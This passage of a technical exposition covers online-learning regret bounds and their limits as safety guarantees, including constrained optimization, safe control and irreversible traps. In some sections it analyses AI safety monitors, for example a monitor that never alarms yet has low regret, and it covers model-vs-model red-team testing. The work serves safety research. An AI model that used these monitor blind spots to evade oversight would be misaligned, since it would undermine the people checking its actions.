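Suppose a card company uses a filter to approve or block payments of up to $500, and later learns which ones were fraudulent. The loss in each round is the money that the decision cost the company. Rearranging the definition of regret gives, for every rule h on the list,

$$\text{harm of the filter}\;\le\;\text{harm of }h\text{ on the same payments}\;+\;\text{regret}.$$

With 1,000 rules and a million payments, Hedge's regret is at most 1,860 times the largest possible loss, which is $930,000, or 93 cents per payment. Over 100 million payments, the bound falls to about 9 cents per payment. Regret is a sensible safety measure here because the losses add up, so a good week makes up for a bad one. No single loss matters much, and the company eventually sees them all.

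If the company also handled transfers of up to $5 million, the same bound would be $9.3 billion. Whatever the size of the largest possible loss, the bound over a million rounds allows regret equal to 1,860 such losses.

The guarantee also needs a safe comparator. Adding to the list a rule that blocks everything is not enough, even though that rule does no harm. If the loss counts only harm, the filter can satisfy the bound by blocking everything too. If the loss also counts usefulness, the rule's loss may be so high that a harmful filter easily beats it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and the loss is 1 for each admitted attack and 0.25 for each blocked safe request. Blocking everything gives a loss of 2,425, while admitting everything, including every attack, gives a loss of 300 and therefore a regret of −2,125 against the harmless rule.

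Finally, the harm has to appear in the recorded loss. Suppose investigators mistakenly record one type of fraud as honest. The recorded loss then penalizes blocking it, as if an honest sale had been lost, and doesn't penalize approving it. Hedge moves its weight away from the rules that catch this fraud, so a learner with low regret can end up approving more of it.

### Failure rates

If each failure counts as a loss of 1, Hedge's failure rate over a million rounds is at most 0.19 percentage points higher than that of the best of 1,000 rules. A bound on interval regret gives a similar guarantee for every sufficiently long stretch of rounds.

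Safety requirements often concern the failure rate among dangerous cases only. In *CENTRY*, a paper on monitoring the risk from deployed AI systems, Banerjee and Raju (2026) note that low total or average policy regret does not bound the rate of dangerous false negatives. Such a bound would need further assumptions and a suitable comparator.

For example, suppose a monitor checks a million actions of an AI system, and 100 of them are dangerous. A monitor that never raises an alarm makes 100 errors, so its regret is at most 100 even against a perfect rule. This is far below Hedge's bound of 1,860 for 1,000 rules, yet the monitor misses every dangerous action. Counting each miss as 1,000 errors doesn't help, because it raises the monitor's loss to 100,000 but also raises the bound to 1.86 million. It does help to make the stronger assumption that one of the rules is perfect. The halving algorithm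 then makes at most nine errors, so it catches at least 91 of the 100 dangerous actions.

### Limits that the learner sees too late

Instead of putting harm and usefulness into one loss, a designer can treat safety as a constraint. In each round the learner chooses an action xₜ, which is a vector of numbers, and then sees a loss function fₜ and a constraint function gₜ. The action was safe if gₜ(xₜ) ≤ 0. The learner tries to keep two totals low at once. One is its regret against the best fixed action that is safe in every round, and the other is the cumulative violation,

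$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(g_t(x_t),\,0\big).$$

The theory assumes that at least one fixed action satisfies every constraint. A stronger benchmark would include actions that satisfy the constraints only in total over the horizon. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), Mannor and colleagues proved that no learner can then keep both regret and total constraint violation sublinear.

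Early work used a weaker measure of violation. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) gave an algorithm with regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4), but measured violation by summing the values of the constraint function without the maximum. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that rounds well inside the limit can then cancel violations, so that ten rounds at −0.1 make up for one at +1. They summed the squares of the violations instead, which makes one breach of 0.8 count as much as 6,400 breaches of 0.01, and also derived bounds on the violation in a single round. But their constraint is the same in every round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) notes that work on adversarial constraints now often uses the sum with the maximum, which rules out cancellation.

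Some violations are unavoidable because the learner acts before it sees the constraint. The algorithm in Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, keeps a point that satisfies every constraint so far and plays it in the next round. If the new constraint excludes that point, the learner has to move, and the violation is at most proportional to the distance it moves. So keeping the total movement small limits the cumulative violation. Both regret and violation are of order √T for convex losses, and of order log T if the losses curve upwards everywhere.

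In two dimensions the violation can be smaller. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) studies a learner that takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies all constraints so far. A violation occurs when a new constraint cuts off the part of the safe region that contains the learner's point. Let p be the distance from that point to the remaining safe region, and w the width of the cut.

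A narrow slice shortens the region's perimeter by order p. The perimeter is finite, so the violations from narrow slices add up to at most a constant. A wide slice, of width w, shortens the perimeter by only about p²/w, but it also reduces the area by at least pw/2. The product of the two reductions is of order p³ whatever the width. Since neither the perimeter nor the area can fall below zero, the violations add up to at most order T^(1/3). If the diameter of the region and the steepest slope of the constraints are both 1, the bound for a million rounds is 400.

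The three authors' next paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), shows that an adversary can force this algorithm to a total violation of order T^(1/4) in two dimensions, which disproves their conjecture that the total is constant in that case. The exponent approaches 1/2 as the dimension grows. A different algorithm might still do much better, since the best known lower bound for algorithms in general doesn't grow with T. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, reduce violation by accepting more regret. For example, they can reduce violation to order T^(1/4) with regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

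Even a bound on cumulative violation that does not grow with time can allow a large violation in a single round. Suppose a filter admits requests with a risk score below a threshold between 0 and 1, and each attack shows that the threshold must be no higher than that attack's score. The filter lowers its threshold when an attack reveals a lower limit, and never raises it above a known limit. Each violation then shrinks the range of thresholds that could still be safe by at least its own size, so the cumulative violation never exceeds 1. But if the threshold is 0.9 when the first attack arrives with a score of 0.1, the filter admits the attack, and the violation in that round is 0.8. The bound does not limit how much harm that attack does.

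### Limits that the learner sees in time

The learner can avoid all violations if it knows the safe set before each action. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (Zhang and Mo, 2026) studies a controller that divides wireless transmission time among several sensors. The latest reading from each sensor must never exceed an age limit. Before each time slot, the controller knows the age of every reading and how well each link works, so it can calculate exactly which divisions of the slot are safe.

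If a sensor with a reading of age A gets an effective share r of the slot, the reading's new age in the model is 1 + (1 − r)A. With a deadline of 10 and a current age of 10, the sensor therefore needs a share of at least 0.1. The controller proposes a division of the slot based on past losses, moves it to the nearest safe division, uses that, and takes a gradient step from there. Moving to the safe set never takes the controller further from a safe comparator, so the usual proof for gradient descent still works. The controller has no violations in any slot, and its regret is of order √T against any fixed division that is safe throughout.

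In a test with four sensors and a hostile channel, Zhang and Mo's controller missed no deadlines in ten runs. Four other methods missed deadlines in 1.65% to 64% of slots. The best of the four was designed to keep long-run violations low.

The guarantee requires a safe action to exist in every slot. Suppose all four readings have age 10 and interference leaves only 30% of each sensor's transmission time usable. Each sensor then needs a third of the slot to stay safe, so the four together need more than the whole slot. The guarantee also covers only the age in the model. The model treats service as a smooth flow, so individual lost packets can still cause a missed deadline.

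A request filter is rarely in this position, because it doesn't know which requests are attacks until it has acted. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) shows that zero violation is also possible in an intermediate case, where the constraints change slowly and the last one is therefore a good guide to the next.

### When low regret and a low peak come apart

Often the requirement is that some quantity must never go too far, such as the temperature of a reactor. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, compares this requirement with regret in a system simple enough to solve exactly:

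$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad x_0=0.$$

Here xₜ is the deviation from the target, uₜ is the controller's correction, and wₜ is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that an adversary chooses. The constant a determines how much a deviation grows or shrinks by itself. The controller is given only that a lies between −Δ and Δ. The peak is the largest value that |xₜ| reaches.

Ho proves that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. To force it, the adversary first pushes in the same direction as the controller's first correction, or in either direction if there is none, so x₁ has size at least 1. The controller learns nothing about a from x₁, because a was multiplied by zero. After the controller chooses u₁, the adversary sets a to Δ or −Δ, whichever makes a·x₁ point the same way as u₁, and pushes that way again. The next deviation has size Δ|x₁| + |u₁| + 1, which is at least 1 + Δ.

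The controller that achieves this peak keeps track of the interval of all values of a that fit the data so far, and uses the midpoint as its estimate of a. Suppose Δ = 5. After a first push to x₁ = 1, the midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing, and the adversary can drive x to 6. But only a = 5 is consistent with such a large jump, so this identifies a exactly, and the controller can keep the deviation within 1 from then on. If the adversary instead drives x only to 4, a must lie between 3 and 5. The controller then uses 4, which is off by at most 1, so the next deviation is at most 4 + 1 = 5. In general, a larger deviation gives a more precise measurement of a, and Ho shows that this controller always keeps the peak at or below 1 + Δ.

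For regret, the comparator is a controller designed with the true value of a, which cancels each deviation completely and leaves only the latest disturbance. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the deviation exceeds 1 + ε, for a small ε > 0, and 0 otherwise. The comparator's loss is then always 0. Ho constructs a bad controller by adding a push to the midpoint controller in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last. A push throws the system far off target, but the next measurement gives a very precise estimate of a, so the controller soon brings the system back. After an initial period, each push causes at most three losses. A million rounds contain 19 pushes, so the regret is at most 57 plus a constant, and it grows only with log T. The peak deviation, however, grows without limit because the pushes do.

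This loss ignores how large a deviation is, but adding up the sizes of the deviations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each push comes twice as late as the one before, and the push in round t has size of order √t. The pushes then add up to order √T, and the total regret is also of order √T, but the peak deviation is still unbounded as T grows.

The second construction shows that the midpoint controller, which has the best possible peak, can have linear regret when the loss is the size of the deviation. Again let Δ = 5. The adversary sets a = 1, makes a first disturbance of 1/6, and then stops. The midpoint is 0, so the controller makes no correction, and with a = 1 the deviation stays at 1/6. Each new measurement shows only that a lies between −5 and 7, which the controller already knew, so the midpoint stays at 0 and the controller never acts. The comparator would have removed the deviation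 after one round, so the regret is (T − 1)/6, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds, even though the deviation stays far below the guaranteed limit of 6.

| Criterion | Midpoint controller | Controller with growing pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case peak | 1 + Δ | Unbounded |
| Regret, counting deviations above 1 + ε | Constant | Order log T |
| Regret, adding up the sizes of deviations | Order T | Order √T, with pushes of order √t |

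The loss therefore determines which of the two controllers has lower regret. Under the second loss, the controller with the unbounded peak has lower regret.

Ho's result proves that neither low regret nor a safe peak implies the other, but not that the two conflict. The dangerous controller deliberately pushes the system off target, which few engineers would design it to do, and an ordinary algorithm with low regret might have a moderate peak. The midpoint controller has linear regret, but Ho points out that other controllers also achieve the best peak, since the midpoint is required only in the most dangerous situations.

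The exact value of 1 + Δ also depends on a favourable setting in which the system has one dimension, the controller measures it perfectly, and corrections of any size carry no penalty. Most importantly, a never changes. If the adversary could choose a new a in every round and Δ were at least 1, no controller could guarantee a finite peak.

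## How bad can early mistakes be?

The harm from a learner's mistakes depends on their number, timing and severity. A mistake bound limits only the number. If a payment filter can make at most ten mistakes, these could be ten blocked sales in its first hour or ten stolen transfers of $5 million each in its fifth year. A regret bound limits how far the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best rule, but the excess can come from many small losses or a few large ones, at any time. When the class of rules is large, the bound also takes a very long time to become useful.

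### How long the bound stays too weak

Hedge's bound on average regret per round is √(ln N / 2T). It falls to a target ε only after

$$T=\frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. For a target of 1%, this is 5,000 ln N.

| Average regret | 1,000 rules | A million rules | All rules of 10¹² bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350 rounds | 690 | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1% | 35,000 | 69,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1% | 3.5 million | 6.9 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

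A neural network with about 60 billion parameters takes up roughly 10¹² bits, so the last column treats every possible setting of such a network as a separate expert. At a billion requests a day, the bound would take about 9,500 years to fall to 1% of the number of rounds. For the first 3.5 × 10¹¹ rounds, it exceeds the number of rounds, so it would hold even if the filter got every request wrong.

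A better algorithm can't shorten this by much in the worst case. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice* (2015) proves a lower bound on regret for finite numbers of rounds and experts. With 1,000 experts, the bound's correction terms are so large that it is negative and therefore useless. With 2^(10¹²) experts and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ rounds, the correction terms are relatively small, and the lower bound almost equals Hedge's upper bound.

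That result allows the experts to have any losses, but the rules in a real class may behave alike. If the network's Littlestone dimension were the full 10¹², the adversary from the section on mistake bounds could still keep average regret above 1% for about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ rounds. The dimension may be far lower, since many parameter settings give the same answers, but it is hard to compute.

These lower bounds come from labels set by coin flips, which nobody can predict, so a real filter won't necessarily perform badly for 9,500 years. It may do well within days on ordinary requests, but evidence for that has to come from tests or assumptions about the data, because the regret bound doesn't provide any that early.

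The wait is longer if the learner sees only the result of its own action. With ten possible actions and 1,000 experts, Exp4's bound takes about 1.4 million rounds to reach 1%, 40 times as long as Hedge's. Chase, Ito and Mehalel prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) that the best possible regret is of order √(TK log(N/K)) for K actions. So when there are far more experts than actions, every learner's worst-case wait grows roughly in proportion to K.

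### When accidents are rare

Rare accidents are hard to learn from, because a dangerous expert looks safe most of the time. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses this difficulty to prove a lower bound. In its hard case, the best expert never has a loss, and each of the others has a positive loss only rarely. A learner can rule out an expert after one loss, but an expert with no losses so far may not be the best one.

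Suppose one of 1,000 experts is safe and each of the others has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident in every round. After each round, the learner sees which experts would have caused an accident, including those it didn't follow, but it still needs about 75,000 rounds on average to identify all 999 dangerous ones. A learner that always follows an expert with a clean record has about 6.5 accidents on average, and no strategy has fewer if nothing else distinguishes the experts. For most of those 75,000 rounds, it has about one accident every 10,000 rounds, which is hardly better than choosing an expert at random. The expected number of accidents is the same whether each one costs $100 or $100 million.

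### Mistakes can also come late

An adversary can delay a learner's mistakes past the early rounds. Littlestone's point about repeating a familiar request applies to Hedge too. Suppose a filter runs Hedge on 1,000 rules with a learning rate of 0.0074, which is the right rate for a million rounds. For the first 990,000 rounds, all the rules agree and are correct. Then a new type of request arrives, which only one rule labels correctly.

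The rules still have equal weights, so the filter follows the right one with probability 1 in 1,000. It errs in about 495 of the next 500 rounds, and about 930 times before it has fully switched to that rule. The same would have happened on the first day, because the 990,000 correct answers gave no information about which rule would handle the new requests.

Regret also doesn't show how severe each mistake is. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of a program that chooses drug treatments, where doctors would want to distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where a program repeats a task in episodes and learns from the rewards. An episode's shortfall is the expected reward of the best strategy minus that of the strategy the program used. Under the paper's uniform-PAC guarantee,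 with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N(ε, δ) episodes have a shortfall above ε, for every ε at once.

This implies a regret bound. Each episode's shortfall equals the length of the range of ε below it. Adding up the shortfalls of K episodes therefore gives the same result as counting, for each ε, the episodes whose shortfall exceeds it, and then integrating the counts:

$$\text{Regret}(K)\;\le\;\int_0^H\min\{K,\,N(\varepsilon,\delta)\}\,d\varepsilon,$$

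where H is the largest possible shortfall. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this integral can't be improved without further assumptions.

For example, let H = 1 and N = 100/ε². Over a million episodes, the regret is at most 19,900. That regret bound alone would allow nearly 40,000 episodes with a shortfall just above 0.5, but the uniform-PAC guarantee allows only 400.

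Those 400 can still come at any time. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a uniform-PAC learner may use a very bad strategy in some extremely late round. It proposes a stricter guarantee that caps the shortfall in each round at an amount that shrinks over time. A learner can meet this guarantee when exploring an environment that doesn't change, but not when facing an adversary. As long as two plausible rules disagree on some request, the adversary can send that request at any time and make the learner err with probability at least one half.

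### Does a long record use up the allowance?

Let B be a bound on the learner's regret over the whole horizon, and let R(h) be its regret so far against a rule h. Over any later stretch of rounds within the horizon,

$$\text{learner's loss}-\text{loss of }h\;\le\;B-R(h).$$

With 1,000 rules and a million rounds, B is 1,860. If the filter's regret so far is 860, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong, even if h gets them all right, without exceeding the bound. A filter that has done better than h has negative regret, so it could make even more mistakes and stay within the bound.

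AI safety researchers have debated whether regret bounds can support any confidence in a trained model, given this problem. One idea is to have the model incur all the regret the bound allows during training. After a million rounds the bound grows by only about 0.001 per round, so a learner whose regret had already reached the bound could do hardly any worse than h from then on. But this is infeasible, because the designers would have to know the exact bound and their training would have to find every mistake the model could make.

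A more modest defence relies only on average performance, and applies to tasks that designers can repeat. Suppose one model has to find inputs on which another model behaves dangerously. If it is guaranteed to fail at most 1,000 more times than the best rule in the class, and that rule would succeed every time, then 1,001 attempts must include a success. That many attempts may be a tiny part of the training run. A tester that fails 10% of the time wastes 10% of the tests, which is much less serious than approving a model that is dangerous on 10% of its inputs.

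A critic can object that the model under test keeps changing during training, so the failed searches might all fall on the version that matters. The designers can respond by freezing a promising version and testing it for much longer. This helps only if the class contains a rule that can find the flaws. If no rule in the class can find them, a tester with no regret can still fail every time.

The mistakes that the bound allows can also happen after deployment, when new kinds of questions arrive. The model then needs corrections, and human supervisors may be far too slow to supply them. Defenders of the approach accept this but note that every learning system needs new data when the world changes. They hope to break questions into pieces so simple that people have little left to do. They also concede that corrections generally come too late to prevent a catastrophic failure. The argument is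 therefore much stronger for laboratory tests and low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm, than for a deployed system that can cause a disaster in one step.

### Giving trusted rules a head start

Designers can give a rule they already trust a larger starting weight, which shortens the wait until average regret against it is small. If the rule's share of the total weight is w, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in Hedge's bound. With the best η for that rule, average regret against it falls to 1% or less after 5,000 ln(1/w) rounds. If the rule has half the weight, this takes about 3,500 rounds, even if the other half is spread over 2^(10¹²) alternatives. Designers can also favour simple rules by giving each rule a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits needed to describe it. The wait is then about 3,500 rounds per bit, or 3.5 million rounds for a 1,000-bit rule, however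 many complicated rules the class contains.

Giving a trusted rule more starting weight slows learning if that rule is wrong. With 1,000 rules, a million rounds and the best η for a favourite that starts with half the weight, the regret bound against the favourite falls from 1,860 to 589, but the bound against each of the others rises to about 3,520. The trade-off is worse when the learner sees only its own losses, because it must then depart from the favourite to learn anything about the alternatives.

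### When the best rule rarely errs

*Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) calls bounds of order √(T log N) "zeroth-order", because they depend on the horizon and not on the losses. Small-loss bounds replace T with the total loss of the best rule, L\*. To prove one for Hedge, replace Hoeffding's lemma with the fact that the curve e^(−ηx) lies below the straight line between its endpoints at x = 0 and x = 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

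$$\hat L\;\le\;\frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

where L̂ is Hedge's expected total loss. With the right η, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}+\ln N.$$

For 1,000 rules and a million rounds, this bound is 7 if the best rule makes no mistakes, 44 if it makes 100, and 379 if it makes 10,000. If the best rule makes 300,000 mistakes, the bound is 2,043, which is worse than the ordinary bound of 1,860.

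The learner has to react quickly to benefit. With η = ln 2, the filter that met a new type of request after 990,000 rounds makes at most 14 errors instead of 930. But if the best rule errs 300,000 times, the bound for that η allows about 116,000 more errors than that. Nobody knows L\* beforehand, so a practical learner has to adjust η as losses accumulate.

The bound is still weak for very large classes, even when the best rule has a small loss. If each rule takes 10¹² bits to describe, the term ln N alone is 6.9 × 10¹¹. Even if one rule is perfect, the bound takes 6.9 × 10¹³ rounds to reach 1%. That is 50 times fewer rounds than before, but still almost 200 years at a billion requests a day.

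### Limiting bad runs and exposure

Interval guarantees limit how many extra errors an adversary can concentrate in a short period. But tuning Fixed Share to allow at most 86 extra errors in any 1,000 consecutive rounds raises the bound over a million rounds from 1,860 to about 86,000. The 86 errors can still come one after another, and no interval guarantee of this kind rules out a mistake in a particular round.

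The cost of that mistake is easier to control if the designer can cap what is at stake. Imagine a bank that will accept total losses of D from a filter that approves transfers. One of its rules is perfect, and the filter uses halving. If n rules still fit the data, the filter can make at most m = ⌊log₂ n⌋ more mistakes. The bank sets

$$\text{largest transfer}=\frac{\text{what remains of }D}{m}.$$

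The loss from each mistake can be limited to 1/m of the remaining budget, where m is the maximum number of mistakes still possible. Each mistake leaves at most m − 1 more, so the total loss never exceeds the starting budget D, whenever the mistakes come. With D = $1 million and 1,024 rules, m is 10 and the limit starts at $100,000. If correct answers eliminate all but 16 rules, m falls to 4 and the limit rises to $250,000.

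The limit rises only when the filter eliminates a rule. Familiar transfers on which all the remaining rules agree don't raise it, however many there are. If the limit instead doubled after every 1,000 transfers without an error, a thief could easily exploit it by waiting until it was high and then trying something new.

This scheme delays useful large transfers, and its guarantee no longer holds if no rule is perfect. It also can't remove the harm that any learner must risk while it learns, such as the early peak in Ho's control problem. Most importantly, the designer must be able to enforce the cap, as a bank can by limiting the size of a transfer. A company can't limit how far a confidential file spreads once its filter has released it.

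## Why can trial and error not learn to avoid irreversible harm?

An irreversible mistake, such as releasing a confidential file, is one that no later action can repair. Low-regret learners improve by making mistakes, which works only if they can still gain something afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried, with no information about which leads to Heaven and which to Hell. In Heaven it receives a reward of 1 in every round, whatever it does, and in Hell it always receives 0.

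Regret here is the total reward of the best strategy minus the learner's. Let p be the probability that the learner picks the first action. It has no information yet, so p is the same whichever action leads to Heaven. Over T rounds, the expected regret is (1 − p)T if the first action leads to Heaven and pT if the second one does. These add up to T, so

$$\max\{(1-p)T,\;pT\}\;\ge\;\frac T2.$$

Every learner therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds. Waiting doesn't help. Suppose a third action lets the learner stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per round. After t rounds of waiting, it has lost t/2 relative to Heaven, and a blind choice then loses another (T − t)/2 on average over the two worlds. The total is T/2 no matter when the learner leaves, or whether it leaves at all.

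Osband and Van Roy (2016) point out in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that the T/2 bound holds even if the learner knows everything about the problem except which action is right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits an example of this kind to Marcus Hutter in 2005. No adversary reacts to the learner, and the learner sees its reward in every round, but the first informative reward comes after the only decision that matters.

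### How standard theory avoids traps

Theorists usually study such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. In each round the learner sees the current state of the world and chooses an action, and the state and action alone determine the probabilities of each reward and next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Heaven or Hell is an MDP with three states, two of which the learner can never leave. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to T.

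Regret in an MDP usually compares the learner with the best policy followed from the start, in the states that policy would have reached. It therefore counts the loss from entering a trap, as policy regret does. Theorists have to add assumptions to keep this regret sublinear.

Many guarantees assume resets, which return the learner to its starting state after a fixed number of rounds. If Heaven or Hell resets every 100 rounds, the learner can try one action and, if it ends up in Hell, choose the other after the reset. Its regret is at most 100, however long it continues. Kosoy objects that such a method allows many fatal mistakes during training. Those mistakes may be fine in a simulator, but if the simulator leaves out details that matter, they are not fine with a real spaceship or surgical patient.

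Other guarantees assume that the learner can always recover from its mistakes. The table lists the usual versions of this assumption, each of which includes the ones above it, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) explains.

| Type of MDP | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy can get from any state to any other |
| Unichain | Every policy ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting |
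| Weakly communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good |
| Multichain | None |

Heaven or Hell belongs only to the last type. An MDP is communicating if some policy leads from any state to any other, without exceptions. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily a learner can recover in such an MDP by its diameter D. This is the average number of rounds that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With S states and A actions, their algorithm UCRL2 has a regret of at most

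$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. D appears in the bound because a single experiment can take the learner to a bad region that it needs up to D rounds to leave.

Suppose Heaven and Hell each have an exit that works one time in 1,000. Getting from Hell to Heaven then takes 1,001 rounds on average, so D = 1,001. A wrong choice loses about 1,000 units of reward, which is small over a million rounds. The general bound is far looser, and with three actions and δ = 1% it exceeds T until T reaches about a trillion rounds. As the exits become less reliable, both D and the actual loss grow without limit. If there are no exits, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

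UCRL2 doesn't need D as an input. It follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP that is plausible given the data so far. In Heaven or Hell, this means assuming that an untried action leads to Heaven. If D is finite, the learner can recover when this assumption is wrong. But it can't test whether D is finite without risking a trap, because testing whether an action is reversible means taking it and trying to get back.

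A learner can sometimes recover from a mistake without returning to its earlier state. A robot that breaks one of two identical tools can still do its job with the other. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, require only that rewards can recover. After any k actions, a learner that then finds out which environment it is in must be able to match the total reward of one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. For any countable list of environments that meet this condition, they construct a policy that reaches the best possible long-run average reward in each one.

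In real systems, mistakes are often irreversible. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and can't climb back. The paper's algorithms find optimal or nearly optimal policies even in multichain MDPs, but the learner must already know which states each action can lead to. It also needs data from every relevant region, which may require a simulator or several separate runs. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that knew where each action can lead would know that both choices are final but not which one is good, so another learner would have to find that out.

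### Why a learner in Hell can count as optimal

Theorists can also lower the standard by comparing the learner only with what is still possible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

in every environment of a given class. Here hₜ is everything that happened before round t. V^π is the agent's expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\* is the most that any policy could still achieve. The weak version requires only the average of these gaps to go to zero.

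In Hell every policy gets 0, so the gap is zero, and an agent that walked into Hell in the first round counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable when learning in environments with states that the agent can't leave. Ordinary regret also fails to count this kind of harm when the data react to the learner.

### Survival is a product

Suppose a learner that has survived so far has a probability rₜ of causing a catastrophe in round t, after which nothing else matters. Its chance of surviving T rounds is

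$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big).$$

Suppose the risk of irreversible harm in round t is rₜ = 1/(2√t), which starts at 50% and falls to 0.5% by round 10,000. The risks over T rounds add up to about √T, so the average risk goes to zero as T grows, and the learner is no-regret compared with a policy that carries no risk. Over 10,000 rounds the average risk is only about 1%, but the risks add up to more than 99, so the chance of survival is below e⁻⁹⁹, or less than 1 in 10⁴³.

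| Risk in round t | Sum of risks over 10,000 rounds | Chance of surviving 10,000 rounds | Chance of surviving a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(2√t) | 99.3 | Below 10⁻⁴³ | Below 10⁻⁴³³ |
| 1/(2t) | 4.9 | 0.56% | 0.056% |
| 1/T^(3/2) | 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |

In the second row, the total risk grows only with log T, which would be an excellent regret bound for ordinary losses, yet the learner almost certainly doesn't survive. In the last row the total itself goes to zero as the horizon grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this subconstant regret and argue that safety requires it. They define regret as a difference between two chances of survival,

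$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r^*_t)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t),$$

where r\*ₜ is the comparator's risk. The sum of the risks is never smaller than the chance of a catastrophe, so if the sum goes to zero, this regret does too.

To achieve subconstant regret, a learner must be cautious from the first round, and more cautious the longer it will run, because its total risk can't go to zero if its first-round risk stays the same whatever the horizon. The comparator must also be safe. Over 10,000 rounds, a comparator with a 1% risk of catastrophe per round is almost certain to cause one, so even a learner that is certain to cause a catastrophe has almost no regret against it.

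The learner's record is a poor guide to these risks. Plaut and colleagues note that in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. A learner with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per round has a 37% chance of surviving its first 1,000 rounds. If it does, its chance of surviving the next 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

### Agents that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that asymptotic optimality is not easy to achieve safely, even though the criterion doesn't count past disasters. Their agents are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also make a "No Heaven" assumption about the true environment, which rules out any course of action whose value approaches the maximum, as it would if near-perfect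 rewards continued forever.

Suppose an agent has walked along a cliff edge five times and never does so again, although it keeps getting the chance. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that a sixth walk brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world too. The agent never takes the sixth walk, so its experiences and behavior are the same in both worlds.

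In the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the agent reaches the cliff. Under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1, so the gap between the two values never shrinks to zero and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. To be strongly asymptotically optimal everywhere, an agent must therefore repeat every computable behaviour infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

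If a behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this bound is below 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it goes to zero as n grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if, from some point on, no recurring situation offers a real chance of it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its power. So the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The result for weak asymptotic optimality is similar but covers only dangerous opportunities that keep recurring with some positive frequency.

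Such agents exist in theory, although Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) avoids this limit with Inq, an agent that explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it plans only a bounded distance ahead. Cohen and colleagues note that their conclusion applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption.

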